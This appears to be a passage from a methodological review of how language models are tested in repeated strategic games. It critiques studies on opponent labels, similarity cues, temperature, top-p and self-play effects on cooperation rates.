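*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* used many more fixed opponents than most studies. It entered language models in a tournament against 240 strategies, drawn from Robert Axelrod's 1980 tournament and later work, and repeated each pairing with 20 random seeds. It reports that the models matched or outperformed the best classical strategies and shared their main traits of cooperating first, retaliating after a defection and sometimes forgiving.

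Two choices limit what the tournament can show about any model's disposition. The paper does not name the models, so other researchers cannot repeat the test on the same ones. The researchers also tried several prompts in a pilot and kept the one that gave the most consistent results. This reduces noise, but the tournament then uses only a prompt chosen for stability, so it cannot show how stable the models are across prompts.

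In a second experiment, the opponent switched strategy mid-game. When a cooperative opponent began to defect, the models' cooperation rate dropped by about 20 per cent and then slowly recovered. The researchers describe this as detecting a change and adapting to it. But a reactive player with *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.1 would go from 90 to 10 per cent cooperation one round after such a switch without detecting anything, because its rule doesn't change. Evidence of learning would be a change in how the model responds to the same recent moves. The slow recovery also suggests that the models adapted poorly, because cooperating with an opponent that now always defects loses points.

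The comparison with people is unreliable because it involved ten participants and the paper contradicts itself on the result. According to the abstract, the models rival or surpass human adaptability, but the introduction describes them as slower than people. In the results table, the models took 3.7 rounds to recover after a switch, while people took 5.4. The table also gives a recovery time for opponents that never switched.

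The payoffs in that table do not fit its cooperation rates either. The table gives the models a cooperation rate of 81.4 per cent and a payoff of 4.25. Under the tournament's rules, a player with that rate can earn at most 3.37 points per round, even if its opponent always cooperates. Unless the two columns cover different rounds or use different scales, one of them is wrong. The tournament is a useful example of how to vary opponents, but its numbers on adaptation should carry little weight.

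### Success that depends on the opponent

*Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) provides better evidence on adaptation, using a repeated game of hide-and-seek. The game is matching pennies with two hiding places. The seeker scores +1 for a match and −1 otherwise, and the hider gets the reverse. A player who chooses at random scores zero on average against any opponent, so a clearly negative score means the opponent has found a pattern to exploit.

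Each model played 20 matches of 50 rounds in each role against each opponent. Some opponents followed simple rules, such as win-stay, lose-shift, while others predicted the model's next move from the history. The hardest of the standard six, ToM2, also modelled how another player learns. The table shows the average score per match, out of 50, for a model the researchers trained with reinforcement learning, which uses rewards to reinforce a model's better choices as it practises.

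| Opponent | As seeker | As hider |
|---|---|---|
| Win-stay, lose-shift | +38.3 | +33.4 |
| ToM2 | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | −8.6 | −17.5 |

The model won 88 per cent of rounds as seeker against win-stay, lose-shift, but only about a third as hider against GPT-5.4. If it had been tested only against the first opponent, it would have looked like a highly skilled strategic player. Without matching scores from before the training, the table shows how much success depends on the opponent, but not how much the training contributed.

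In a separate experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on examples of good moves in recorded games against six opponents, including ToM2. Before this training, it scored −13.5 against ToM2 as seeker and −14.4 as hider. Afterwards, the two scores were +2.3 and −1.2. Against GPT-5.4, which was not among the six, the trained model scored +1.9 as seeker but −14.7 as hider, so the training did not make it safe from exploitation by a new opponent.

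A model can also win without understanding its opponent. In a game with two actions, a player makes the same move whether it thinks the opponent has a 51 per cent or a 99 per cent chance of choosing the first action. Xie and colleagues therefore gave GPT-5.4 recorded histories and asked what the opponent expected it to do. Its answers were less accurate than always guessing 50 per cent. When the researchers told it the opponent's true expectation, it chose the best available move in 96.3 per cent of 54 decisions, up from 66.7 per cent. In this game, GPT-5.4 made good use of facts about its opponent that it could not reliably work out from the opponent's moves, so a sentence about the opponent in the prompt can have a large effect on a model's choices.

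### Telling a model that it faces itself

Experiments that vary the opponent can easily confound how the opponent is described with how it behaves. In one part of the study by Anwar and Georgalos, participants chatted before every round with either GPT-5.2 or another person. Tit-for-tat best described 40 per cent of those who faced a person and none of those who faced the model. Unconditional cooperation was the most common strategy against the model. But the model also wrote longer messages and rarely defected first, so the two kinds of opponent differed in more than their label.

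Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, came closer to changing only the label. They used a two-player public goods game of 20 rounds. In each round, each player received 10 points and chose how many to put into a shared pot. The program multiplied the pot by 1.6 and split it equally, so a player who contributed one point got 0.8 back and gave the other player 0.8. GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3 235B. The researchers told each model either that it was playing "one other AI agent" or, falsely, that it was playing a model with its own name. They also told it to prioritise collective welfare, told it to prioritise its own payoff, or gave it neither instruction. They ran 100 games of every combination at temperature 1.

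In the first study, the models also gave their reasoning and read a reminder of the rules and the opponent in every round. In the second study, the researchers used prompts reworded by another model and dropped the reasoning and the reminders. The table shows how many more points per round each model contributed when the prompt gave the model's own name, in games where both players had the same instruction.

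| Model | First study, collective | First study, selfish | Second study, collective | Second study, selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | +3.0 | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | +3.3 | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +2.0 | +0.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | −2.8 | +2.6 | −0.1 | −0.6 |

In the first study, telling a model that its opponent had its own name made all four models less generous under the collective instruction and more generous under the selfish one. With neither instruction, the differences were between 0.1 and 0.5 points. For every model except Llama, differences of 2 to 3 points appeared in the first round, before any moves could have influenced the choice, which is good evidence that the text itself had an effect.

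In the second study most of the effect disappeared, and for Llama and Qwen3 the selfish result reversed. The second study changed the wording, reasoning and reminders together, so it cannot show which was responsible. Long and Teplica describe the changes as conserved across the two studies, but this is true only in the weak sense that some differences remained statistically significant. The first study was little help in predicting whether a model's own name would make it contribute more.

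A third study put four real copies of each model in one game, with 50 games per condition. With the collective instruction, Claude Sonnet 4 contributed up to 2.5 points more per round when its own name appeared in the prompt, whereas in the first study it had contributed slightly less. With neither instruction, it also contributed more at first when its name appeared, but the difference faded in the second half of the game. This pattern would be expected if the name shaped the model's initial prediction of the other players' moves and their actual moves then replaced that prediction.

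It is also unclear whether the models understood the label. The prompt gave a model's name without adding "this is you", so the effect depended on the model knowing its own name. In one record, Claude Sonnet 4 took the name "Claude Sonnet 4" as a sign that it was playing another AI instead of a human. The study also had no condition that named a different model, which would have separated the effect of facing oneself from the effect of seeing any name. The label was also not quite the only change in the first study's collective and selfish prompts, where the instruction came before the description of the opponent in the anonymous version and after it in the named version.

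### Telling a model how similar its opponent is

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, gave models a similarity score for the opponent instead of a name. They told nine models that the other player's way of reaching decisions was a given percentage similar to their own, from 0 to 100 in steps of 10. The models played a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. They were also told that both players saw the same information and were independently maximising their own points. The researchers took ten samples at each similarity level, at temperature 1 and with low reasoning effort where they could set it.

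When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. With a score, the models differed sharply:

| Models | Response to a rising similarity score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | no cooperation at 0%, full cooperation from somewhere between 60% and 80% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | defected at every score |
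| Claude Haiku 4.5 | cooperated most at a score of 80% (in 70% of cases), then fell to zero |
| GPT-4o | mixed the two actions throughout, cooperating slightly more at higher scores |

A short calculation explains the first row. Suppose a player reads the stated percentage similarity as the probability *s* that the other player makes the same choice, and assumes that otherwise the other player defects. Cooperating then earns 2 points with probability *s* and 0 otherwise, or 2*s* on average. Defecting always earns 1 point, so cooperation is better whenever *s* is above one half. With these payoffs, the threshold stays at one half even if the other player sometimes cooperates independently.

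Kundu and colleagues tested this reading on five of the models by changing the payoffs. Multiplying all payoffs by 3 or 10 leaves the threshold at 50 per cent, and it did not qualitatively change the models' choices. Raising the payoff for mutual cooperation from 2 to 5, with a matching increase in the temptation payoff, lowers the threshold to 20 per cent, and a larger increase lowers it to about 10 per cent. As predicted, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma reached nearly full cooperation at scores between 10 and 30 per cent, but GPT-5.4 mini still always defected.

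Across four reasoning-effort settings, Gemini's move from defection to cooperation was most gradual at low effort and very sharp at high effort, close to the calculated threshold. In the models' written reasoning, a judge model found appeals to the player's own payoff in all scenarios and almost none to the players' combined payoff. The cooperation in this experiment therefore seems to have come largely from self-interest, and a tester who recorded only the cooperation rate could easily mistake it for generosity.

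Some models responded differently when the score was worded as a difference, although "20 per cent different" conveys much the same as "80 per cent similar". Gemma cooperated only when the difference was zero, and Claude Haiku stopped cooperating altogether. DeepSeek cooperated slightly less, and the change made little difference to Gemini and GPT-5.4 mini. An earlier, shorter prompt told the model only that it was some percentage similar to its opponent. Models interpreted this in at least three incompatible ways, including as shared style or values and as correlated answers, so the researchers revised the text until one reading predominated. That was a sensible way to study the response to similarity, but the results apply to the clarified prompt, and a casual mention of similarity might have a different effect.

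The signal was harder to use in other games. In a three-player public goods game, only Gemini cooperated at high rates, from 60 per cent similarity upwards. Claude stopped cooperating, and DeepSeek and Gemma never cooperated more than 42 per cent of the time. In Chicken, Gemma always drove straight on at a similarity score of 0. That makes sense if "0 per cent similar" means that the other driver will do the opposite, but not if it means that the two choices are unrelated.

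### Bias or reasonable inference?

Under the standard analysis, none of these labels should matter in a single round, because the players choose at the same moment. Neither choice can cause the other, and defection earns more whatever the other player does. This is causal decision theory, and GPT-5.4 mini's written reasoning followed it even at 100 per cent similarity. Under evidential decision theory, a player instead considers what each choice would indicate about the outcome. If two players reliably reach the same conclusion, a player who cooperates has good evidence that the other will too, and can expect 2 points instead of 1. Philosophers have not settled this dispute, so a tester cannot simply mark either cooperation or defection as an error.

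The evidential argument applies better to some language models than to people. Two copies that read equivalent prompts at temperature 0 should make the same choice. At temperature 1, the copies sample their tokens separately, so if each cooperates with probability 0.6, they make the same choice only 52 per cent of the time. They still share the same probabilities, so their choices will rarely differ if their reasoning almost always leads to one conclusion. Players running the same model under different system prompts can reach different conclusions. In many of the games run by Long and Teplica, one player had a selfish instruction and the other a collective one. According to Kundu and colleagues, another 2026 study found that cooperation depended on whether models expected to reason alike, not on whether they were the same model.

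If a response to similarity is an inference of this kind, it should depend on the payoffs, persist when the prompt is reworded and disappear when the score carries no information. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma passed the payoff test, but Gemma did badly on the wording test. For the third test, Kundu and colleagues told the models that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Gemini and Claude cooperated anyway. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly ignored such scores, but at a score of 100 per cent they still cooperated about 25 and 67 per cent of the time respectively. Gemini, Grok and Qwen also cooperated in some cases when the prompt mentioned a similarity score but described it as unavailable. No model that responded to similarity passed every test.

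The public goods results allow a similar check. A contributor gets back 0.8 of each point it gives and 0.8 of each point the other player gives, so a selfish player gains by contributing if the other player would match more than a quarter of each extra point. Selfish models that gave more to a supposed copy in the first study may have been reasoning sensibly. The collective models' behaviour is harder to justify, because each point contributed raises the two players' total by 0.6 whatever the other player does. A model prioritising collective welfare therefore had no reason to contribute less to a supposed copy, and the lower contributions look like a bias or a misunderstanding of the prompt.

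How informative a label is also depends on its accuracy. Kundu and colleagues had models judge their similarity to other models by reading the others' answers and reasoning, and the models generally gave high similarity scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, they did so even though their answers often disagreed. A model that follows the evidential argument correctly can still lose points if it overestimates how similar its opponent is to itself.

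A tester can separate the effect of an opponent's label from the effect of its behaviour by testing every combination of the two. For example, a model could play the same tit-for-tat program described as "another AI agent", "a copy of you" and "a different model", and then play an always-defector under the same three descriptions. Differences between descriptions in the first round would show the effect of the description alone. If the description works by changing how the model expects its opponent to play, its effect should then shrink over the rounds, as with a game's name. A model that kept cooperating with an always-defector described as its copy would be ignoring clear evidence that the two were not choosing alike.

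## Changing the sampling settings

A tester can keep the model, game, prompt and opponent the same and still record a different cooperation rate, because sampling settings affect how the software turns the model's probabilities into a choice. The best known setting is temperature, which can make a weak preference look strong when it is set low.

### The temperature formula

A model gives every possible next token *i* a score $z_i$. The software converts the scores into probabilities with

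$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

where *T* is the temperature. If only the actions K and W matter, and K's score is higher by *d*, this becomes

$$P(K)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d/T}}.$$

With a gap of 0.5, the software picks K 62 per cent of the time at temperature 1, 73 per cent at 0.5 and 99 per cent at 0.1. At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score. The table shows how often it picks K for four gaps.

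| Gap in K's favour | *T* = 1 | *T* = 0.5 | *T* = 0.1 | *T* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.3% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 73.1% | 99.3% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 55.0% | 73.1% | 100% |
| −0.1 | 47.5% | 45.0% | 26.9% | 0% |

At temperature 0, the first three rows are the same, although the gap of 5 is a strong preference and the gap of 0.1 is a very weak one. In all three cases, a hundred runs would produce the same choice every time and give no more information than a single run.

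The last two rows show that a low temperature can also exaggerate the effect of rewording a prompt. Suppose the rewording changes the gap from 0.1 to −0.1. The cooperation rate then falls by 5 percentage points at temperature 1, but from 100 per cent to zero at temperature 0. Akata and colleagues used temperature 0 and Affonso used temperature 1, so the same small sensitivity to wording could look far larger in the first study than in the second.

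For single-token answers, a tester can convert a rate at temperature 1 to a rate at temperature *T* by raising the odds to the power 1/*T*. A cooperation rate of 60 per cent at temperature 1 means odds of 1.5 to 1. At 0.3, the temperature Ye and colleagues used, the odds become about 3.9 to 1, or 79 per cent. The conversion never changes which action is more likely, which may help to explain why Trhlik and colleagues found no detectable effect of temperature on which country won each comparison.

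### When the model reasons first

The formula applies to one token at a time. For a model that reasons before answering, the probability of an action *a* is an average over all the texts *r* that the model might write first:

$$P_T(a)=\sum_r P_T(r)\,P_T(a\mid r).$$

Suppose that the first word of a model's reasoning determines its choice. One word has a probability of 0.4 and always leads to cooperation, while two others have a probability of 0.3 each and always lead to defection. At temperature 1 the model cooperates 40 per cent of the time. Lowering the temperature makes the most likely word even more likely, so cooperation rises to 47 per cent at 0.5, 90 per cent at 0.1 and 100 per cent at 0. Applying the two-action formula to the 40 per cent cooperation rate would wrongly predict a fall to zero. The choice at temperature 0 can therefore differ from the one the model makes most often at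 temperature 1.

Reasoning can also change the action rates even when the sampling settings are fixed. *Are Large Language Models Strategic Decision Makers?* (Herr, Acero and colleagues, 2024) tested four models, all now old, on 16 versions of a Prisoner's Dilemma prompt. Each version was run 100 times with the answer alone and 100 times with reasoning first. When the label A came first, Llama 3 8B picked it 100 per cent of the time without reasoning and 49 per cent with it. But reasoning did not always weaken the effect of order. When A moved from second place to first, GPT-4 Turbo chose it 10 percentage points more often without reasoning and 22 points less often with reasoning.

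### Top-p and seeds

Many services also offer top-p, a setting that removes unlikely tokens before the draw. The software ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the smallest top-ranked group whose probabilities add up to at least *p*, and rescales those probabilities to sum to 1. If a model cooperates with probability 0.96 and defects with probability 0.04, a top-p of 0.95 leaves only cooperation, so the model never defects. The same setting makes no difference to a model split 60 to 40. Top-p therefore hides rare actions, which is a problem for a tester who wants to know whether a model ever betrays a partner.

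A tester who controls the sampling software and uses the same seed for every run of a prompt will normally get identical runs, which make the model look perfectly stable. Using the same seed for two different prompts does not make their runs a matched pair, because once the replies differ by a single token, the later random draws apply to different texts.

### Why temperature 0 may not give identical replies

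A model that runs on a company's servers can give different replies to the same prompt even at temperature 0. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth, 2024) left Claude 3.5 Sonnet out of its temperature-0 experiments because Anthropic did not guarantee identical outputs at that setting.

Rounding is one cause. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. With three significant digits, for example, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. A server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the group can change the order of the additions.

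These differences in the scores are tiny, but they can decide between two tokens that are almost tied, and the rest of the reply may then change. Long reasoning makes this more likely. If one token in 10,000 flipped in this way, about 39 per cent of 5,000-token replies would contain at least one flip. The company may also change the model or the hardware behind a model name. A tester can estimate how large the problem is by sending one prompt 50 times at temperature 0 and counting how often the choice differs.

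Repeated runs can also be too similar if a service stores its replies and reuses them for identical prompts. Vidler and Walsh (2025), in *Playing games with Large language models*, tried to prevent this on OpenAI's service by regularly changing their access keys and adding a unique identifier to each one-round prompt. The identifier slightly changes the prompt's format, so it could add some prompt variation to the sampling variation that the tester wants to measure.

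### Noise, mixed strategies and uncertainty

If a model picks K in 60 runs out of 100, the variation may be sampling noise, where the model favours K but the software sometimes draws W. The model may instead be playing a mixed strategy, deliberately randomising so that its opponent cannot predict its move. It may also be uncertain about the rules, the payoffs or the opponent, and resolve that uncertainty differently from run to run.

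Lowering the temperature does not distinguish these explanations. A model that answers with one token has no source of randomness except the software's draw, so at temperature 0 a deliberate 60-40 mix also turns into the same choice every time. Changes to the game are more informative:

| Change | Sampling noise | Mixed strategy | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the player's own payoff for one action | The player chooses that action more often | The equilibrium mix does not move towards that action | The result depends on what the model misunderstood |
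| Tell the model the opponent's next move | The worse action may still appear sometimes | The player has no reason to keep mixing | Variation falls if the doubt was about the opponent |
| Spell out what each pair of actions earns | Little changes | Little changes | Variation falls if the doubt was about the payoffs |

The first row's prediction for mixed strategies follows from how each player mixes in equilibrium. Each player's proportions make the *other* player indifferent between its actions, so they depend on the other player's payoffs. Foster's six models did not mix this way in matching pennies. As the matching player, they nearly always chose the action with the larger prize.

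A selfish player has no reason to randomise in a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma, because defection is dominant. In a repeated game, randomising can be useful, for example when a player forgives only some defections, chosen at random.

Another test is to ask the model to randomise. Vidler and Walsh had two copies of GPT-4o-mini play rock-paper-scissors at temperature 1, with 100 one-round games for each of seven prompts. The equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time, but the copies played Rock 77 per cent of the time on average. With one prompt, they played it 75 per cent of the time. Adding the word "randomly" to that prompt raised the rate to 90 per cent, and also stating that randomising was the best strategy gave 87 per cent. An opponent that always played Paper would have won nine games in ten against a player given the prompt that only added "randomly", so the variation in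 that player's moves was not a competent mixed strategy.

In a later series of 1,000 rounds, the copies tied more and more often. Vidler and Walsh suggest that the copies were trying to avoid losing, but chance explains the ties just as well. After round 100, the copies played Rock 89 per cent of the time and Paper 11 per cent. Two players choosing independently at those rates would tie in about 80 per cent of rounds, and the copies tied in 81 per cent.

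Before the main experiment, Kader and Lee (2025), in *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, asked each model 25 times about the rules and winning conditions. The models always answered correctly, so misunderstanding the rules is unlikely to explain the variation in their later choices. Uncertainty about what the other players would do could still explain some of it.

A statistical model can also estimate noise separately from preferences. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, with a gambling task where players bet on whether a coin was in a red or a blue box. Their statistical model had separate parameters for risk aversion, a preference for red, distorted probabilities and choice consistency, which is how reliably a player takes the option it values most. The reasoning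 models o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 chose very consistently, while GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were more variable, as were the human players. The task had no opponent to outguess, so a low consistency score could not reflect a deliberate mixed strategy. In a strategic game it could, so the tester would have to add mixing to the statistical model.

A rate of 50 per cent can arise without any randomness. In the experiment by Herr and colleagues, Llama 3 8B picked A exactly half the time when B came first and the model answered without reasoning. The paper's breakdown by instruction implies that it always picked A when told to put its own gain first and always picked B when told to put the common gain first, so the 50 per cent is an average of two fixed responses.

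### How an early draw can decide a whole game

In a repeated game, each sampled move becomes part of the history given to the model in later rounds. In *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems*, Chojnacki (2025) ran 250 repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas of up to 50 rounds with Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from 2023, at temperature 0.1. The prompt described a choice between two investment projects, with payoffs of 7, 5, 3 and 0 dollars. The opponent defected at random, with a probability that was fixed within each game but varied between games.

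When the opponent never defected, the runs formed two groups. The model defected in about 20 per cent of rounds in one group and about 80 per cent in the other. An average over all these runs would describe neither group. The 250 games cover many different opponents, so this result rests on only some of them.

Chojnacki attributes the split entirely to the temperature because the prompt and the history were fixed. But only the opponent's moves in that history were fixed, and the model's own moves differed between runs. Random sampling produced the first difference between runs, and the model's response to its own past moves could have made that difference last. For example, an early defection could have made later ones more likely. Measuring how much the temperature contributed would take runs at several temperatures.

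A low temperature can make runs differ more from one another. Consider a hypothetical player whose two actions have equal scores in the first round. In every later round, repeating its last action scores 0.4 more than switching. At temperature 1, it repeats its last action 60 per cent of the time, so most runs of 20 rounds contain a fair mixture of both actions. At temperature 0.1, it repeats its last action 98 per cent of the time, so about 71 per cent of runs consist of a single action throughout, half of them all cooperation and half all defection. The average cooperation rate is 50 per cent at both temperatures.

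A low temperature is therefore no reason to make only one run. Vidler and Walsh also had copies of GPT-4o-mini play the Prisoner's Dilemma with a prompt stating that mutual defection was the Nash equilibrium. Both copies cooperated in 76 of 100 separate one-round games, but both defected in 99 rounds of a single 100-round series. That series is only one run, and it might have gone very differently after a different opening move.

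### Why studies disagree about temperature

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Kader and Lee found almost no effect in the game of guessing two-thirds of the average, which GAMA-Bench also includes. They estimated how many steps ahead each model reasoned. A level-0 player picks at random from 0 to 100, so the average pick is 50. A level-1 player expects this and picks two-thirds of 50, or about 33. A level-2 player expects 33 and picks about 22, and players at higher levels pick numbers closer to 0.

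They collected 100 answers per condition at temperatures of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, for every model except OpenAI's o1. The estimated levels hardly changed. At 0.75 the answers varied slightly more and were more often incoherent, but they dropped the incoherent answers and kept the planned sample size. They concluded that the models' strategic sophistication was robust to temperature.

The result is useful because the experiment included reasoning models, such as Claude 4 Sonnet, but the method would miss some effects. It treats each answer as the number for some level of reasoning plus a random error. If a higher temperature spreads a model's answers from 33 to anywhere between 31 and 35, the extra spread counts as error and the estimated level stays the same. The experiment also covered only a moderate range of temperatures. The result is good evidence that the depth of reasoning was stable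 over that range, but not that individual answers were.

An effect is more likely to show up in a game that a player can lose with a single bad move. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GTBENCH*, had GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama 34B play at temperature 0.2 against copies of themselves at 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, with 20 matches per experiment. They measured each copy's relative advantage, the difference between the two players' scores divided by the sum of those scores, so 0 means the players did equally well.

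| Copy's temperature | GPT-3.5, deterministic games | CodeLlama, deterministic games | GPT-3.5, games of chance | CodeLlama, games of chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.10 | −0.01 | +0.04 | −0.13 |
| 0.6 | −0.12 | −0.05 | +0.06 | −0.16 |
| 0.8 | −0.34 | −0.10 | +0.02 | −0.16 |

GPT-3.5's −0.34 means that the copy at temperature 0.8 took only a third of the points in the deterministic games, such as tic-tac-toe and Connect Four, which involve no luck. Duan and colleagues conclude that a higher temperature hurts play in deterministic games and that its effect in games of chance depends on the model. Most of the differences are too small to support this. If each of the four deterministic games had its own 20 matches, chance alone would typically move the average by about 0.1, so only the −0.34 is clearly larger than chance would explain. The scores also measure skill and don't include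 a separate figure for the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a change in temperature could alter how often a model cooperates without making it play better or worse.

Free text leaves much more room for variation than a single move. In the study by Shrivastava and colleagues, five models advised the American president during an imagined crisis with China over Taiwan. The researchers ran 20 simulations per model and sampled 20 replies in each at temperature 1. They compared every pair of replies using BERTScore, which estimates how similar two texts are in meaning, and subtracted the result from 1 to get an inconsistency score. In a separate check on general questions, replacing words with synonyms gave an average score of 0.08, rearranging the text 0.17 and changing its meaning 0.37. They treated scores of 0.25 or more as a difference in meaning.

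All five models scored well above the level for synonyms and rearranged text, and the OpenAI models still exceeded it at temperature 0.2. However, replies with a high score can still partly agree. Two replies from GPT-4 scored 0.73 although both recommended an appeal to the United Nations. One also advised withdrawing a destroyer for repairs, and the other advised spending 200 million dollars on automated defences. A tester who recorded only whether each reply recommended diplomacy would have found these two consistent.

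The researchers also compared sampling with paraphrasing. They wrote two alternatives for every bullet point in the prompt, randomly assembled 20 equivalent prompts, and took one reply to each at temperature 0. Paraphrasing caused about as much inconsistency as sampling one prompt at temperature 0.2, or less for GPT-4, and clearly less than sampling at temperature 1. These results do not support the abstract's claim that equivalent prompts can cause more inconsistency than sampling for most of the models. Only larger changes, such as a different crisis or a different role for the model, had effects comparable to sampling at about 0.6 to 0.8 for most models, and those changes could justify different advice.

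In GAMA-Bench, by contrast, one rewrite of the Diner's Dilemma shifted GPT-3.5's choices far more than rerunning the original prompt did. Whether wording or sampling matters more depends on how drastic the paraphrase is, how high the temperature is, and how close the model is to a tie between actions. When the model strongly favours one action, neither a mild paraphrase nor a moderate temperature will change its choices much. When two actions are almost equally likely, a paraphrase can reverse every choice at temperature 0, while at temperature 1 repeated sampling produces both actions under either wording.

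### Models without a temperature setting

Users cannot set the temperature of some models. Kader and Lee could not vary it for o1 when they collected their data in October 2024, so they compared o1 at its provider's setting with other models at a baseline of 0.5. Temperature had little effect on the other models' estimated levels, so o1's different setting probably does not explain its strong results, but they cannot rule this out.

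Support for a temperature setting can change with each model release, so a tester has to check the documentation for the exact version on the day of the test. The tester should also check that the setting has an effect, for example by asking for a random letter 50 times at the lowest temperature and 50 times at the highest. If the answers are equally varied, the service may be ignoring the setting. The same temperature may also have different effects on different services. Shrivastava and colleagues left Claude out of their temperature comparison because Anthropic's scale had a different range from OpenAI's.

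If the provider fixes the temperature, a tester can still make many separate runs at that setting. The share of runs in which the model takes each action estimates how often users of that service would see it, which may matter more to a company than the rate at temperature 0. These runs do not show what the model would do at another temperature. Some services report the probabilities of the most likely tokens, so if the answer is a single token, the tester can see whether another answer was almost as likely. With an open model, the tester can run the same game at several temperatures and measure how much the results change, although another company's model may respond differently.

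Many reasoning models have a setting for reasoning effort, often with levels such as low, medium and high, which influences how much the model writes before it answers. This setting changes the text that comes before the answer, and therefore the model's probabilities for the answer. Temperature only changes how the software draws from those probabilities, so varying one setting is not a substitute for varying the other. More reasoning may make a model's choices more consistent, but it may also lead to a different choice. In the similarity experiment by Kundu and colleagues, the effort level affected how sharply Gemini switched from defection to cooperation, so testers should treat each level as a separate condition. Companies have no common scale for these levels, so "high" may mean far more reasoning for one model than for another.

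## How prompt changes and opponents act together

A tester can measure the effect of a new prompt against one opponent, then return to the old prompt and measure the effect of a new opponent. Those two results predict the effect of changing both only if the two effects add together. They don't if the effect of one change depends on the other, which statisticians call an interaction effect. Repeated games often have interaction effects because each move a model makes enters the history that the other player responds to. If the other player is also a language model, a new prompt changes the first model's moves, which become part of the second model's prompt, and the second model's response then appears in the first model's next prompt.

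### Why a small change can grow in self-play

Suppose two copies of a reactive player each cooperate with probability $x_t$ in round *t*. With *p* and *q* again standing for the chances of cooperating after a cooperation and after a defection, the probability in the next round is

$$x_{t+1} = p\,x_t + q\,(1-x_t) = q + (p-q)\,x_t.$$

Setting $x_{t+1}$ equal to $x_t$ gives the long-run rate in self-play:

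$$x = \frac{q}{1-p+q}.$$

LaPorte and Nowak (2023), in *A geometric process of evolutionary game dynamics*, call this figure the strategy's cooperativity. The table shows what happens when *q* is 0.1 and a new prompt raises *p* from 0.9 to 0.95.

| Opponent | *p* = 0.9 | *p* = 0.95 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, long run | 50% | 52.5% | 2.5 points |
| A copy, long run | 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 points |
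| A copy, ten rounds, both open with cooperation | 72.3% | 84.5% | 12.2 points |
| A copy, ten rounds, both open with defection | 27.7% | 31.0% | 3.3 points |

The direct effect is 2.5 points, because the opponent cooperates half the time and the player is then 5 points more likely to cooperate. A random opponent ignores the extra cooperation, but a copy responds to it. With *r* = *p* − *q* now 0.85, each extra point of cooperation adds 0.85 points in the next round, 0.85² in the round after that, and so on. The total effect is therefore 1/(1 − *r*), or about 6.7, times the direct effect. It does not fully appear within ten rounds, because 23 per cent of the initial distance from the long-run rate remains in round ten.

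Part of the growth comes from giving both copies the new prompt. If only one copy gets it, that copy's long-run rate rises by about 8 points and its partner's by about 6.

A prompt can also change a response that matters only after a mistake. Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, studied players that base each move on both players' last moves and sometimes make the wrong move by accident. Their version of grim trigger defects after anything except mutual cooperation. Win-stay, lose-shift differs only in that it also cooperates after mutual defection. When each strategy plays against a copy of itself, grim trigger's long-run cooperation rate falls towards zero as mistakes become rare, while that of win-stay, lose-shift rises towards 100 per cent.

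Two copies of a model that both play grim trigger will cooperate in all ten rounds of a game if neither defects by accident, and so will two copies that both play win-stay, lose-shift. If one copy defects by accident in round three, the grim-trigger pair defects in every remaining round and finishes with 25 per cent cooperation. The win-stay, lose-shift pair defects in round four, returns to cooperation in round five and finishes with 85 per cent.

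### Four models, four programs and a copy

In October 2026, Ye and colleagues measured how prompt changes and opponents combine, using DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Each model played a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma against tit-for-tat, a random player, an always-cooperator, an always-defector and a copy of itself, with 30 runs per condition. The researchers varied three parts of the prompt:

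| Part | Versions |
|---|---|
| Persona | sentences, a bulleted list or a two-column table |
| Framing | standard game terms, moral terms or terms of risk |
| History | a table or sentences, each with or without summary statistics |

Only one part of the prompt changed at a time, and the runs that varied the framing or the history all used the persona written in sentences. The experiment therefore tests how each part combines with the opponent, but not how the parts combine with one another. In self-play, both copies of the model always had the same version of the prompt.

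For any two versions of a prompt, let $\Delta_o$ be the difference in average cooperation rate against opponent *o*, and $\Delta_{\text{self}}$ the difference in self-play. The measures are

$$S_{\text{fixed}}=\frac{1}{4}\sum_{o}|\Delta_o|,\qquad S_{\text{self}}=|\Delta_{\text{self}}|,\qquad A=S_{\text{self}}-S_{\text{fixed}}.$$

A positive gap *A* means amplification, and a negative gap means attenuation. Taking absolute values first prevents a rise of 20 points against one opponent from cancelling a fall of 20 against another. But it also prevents noise from cancelling, so both sensitivities will usually be above zero even for a model that ignores the change.

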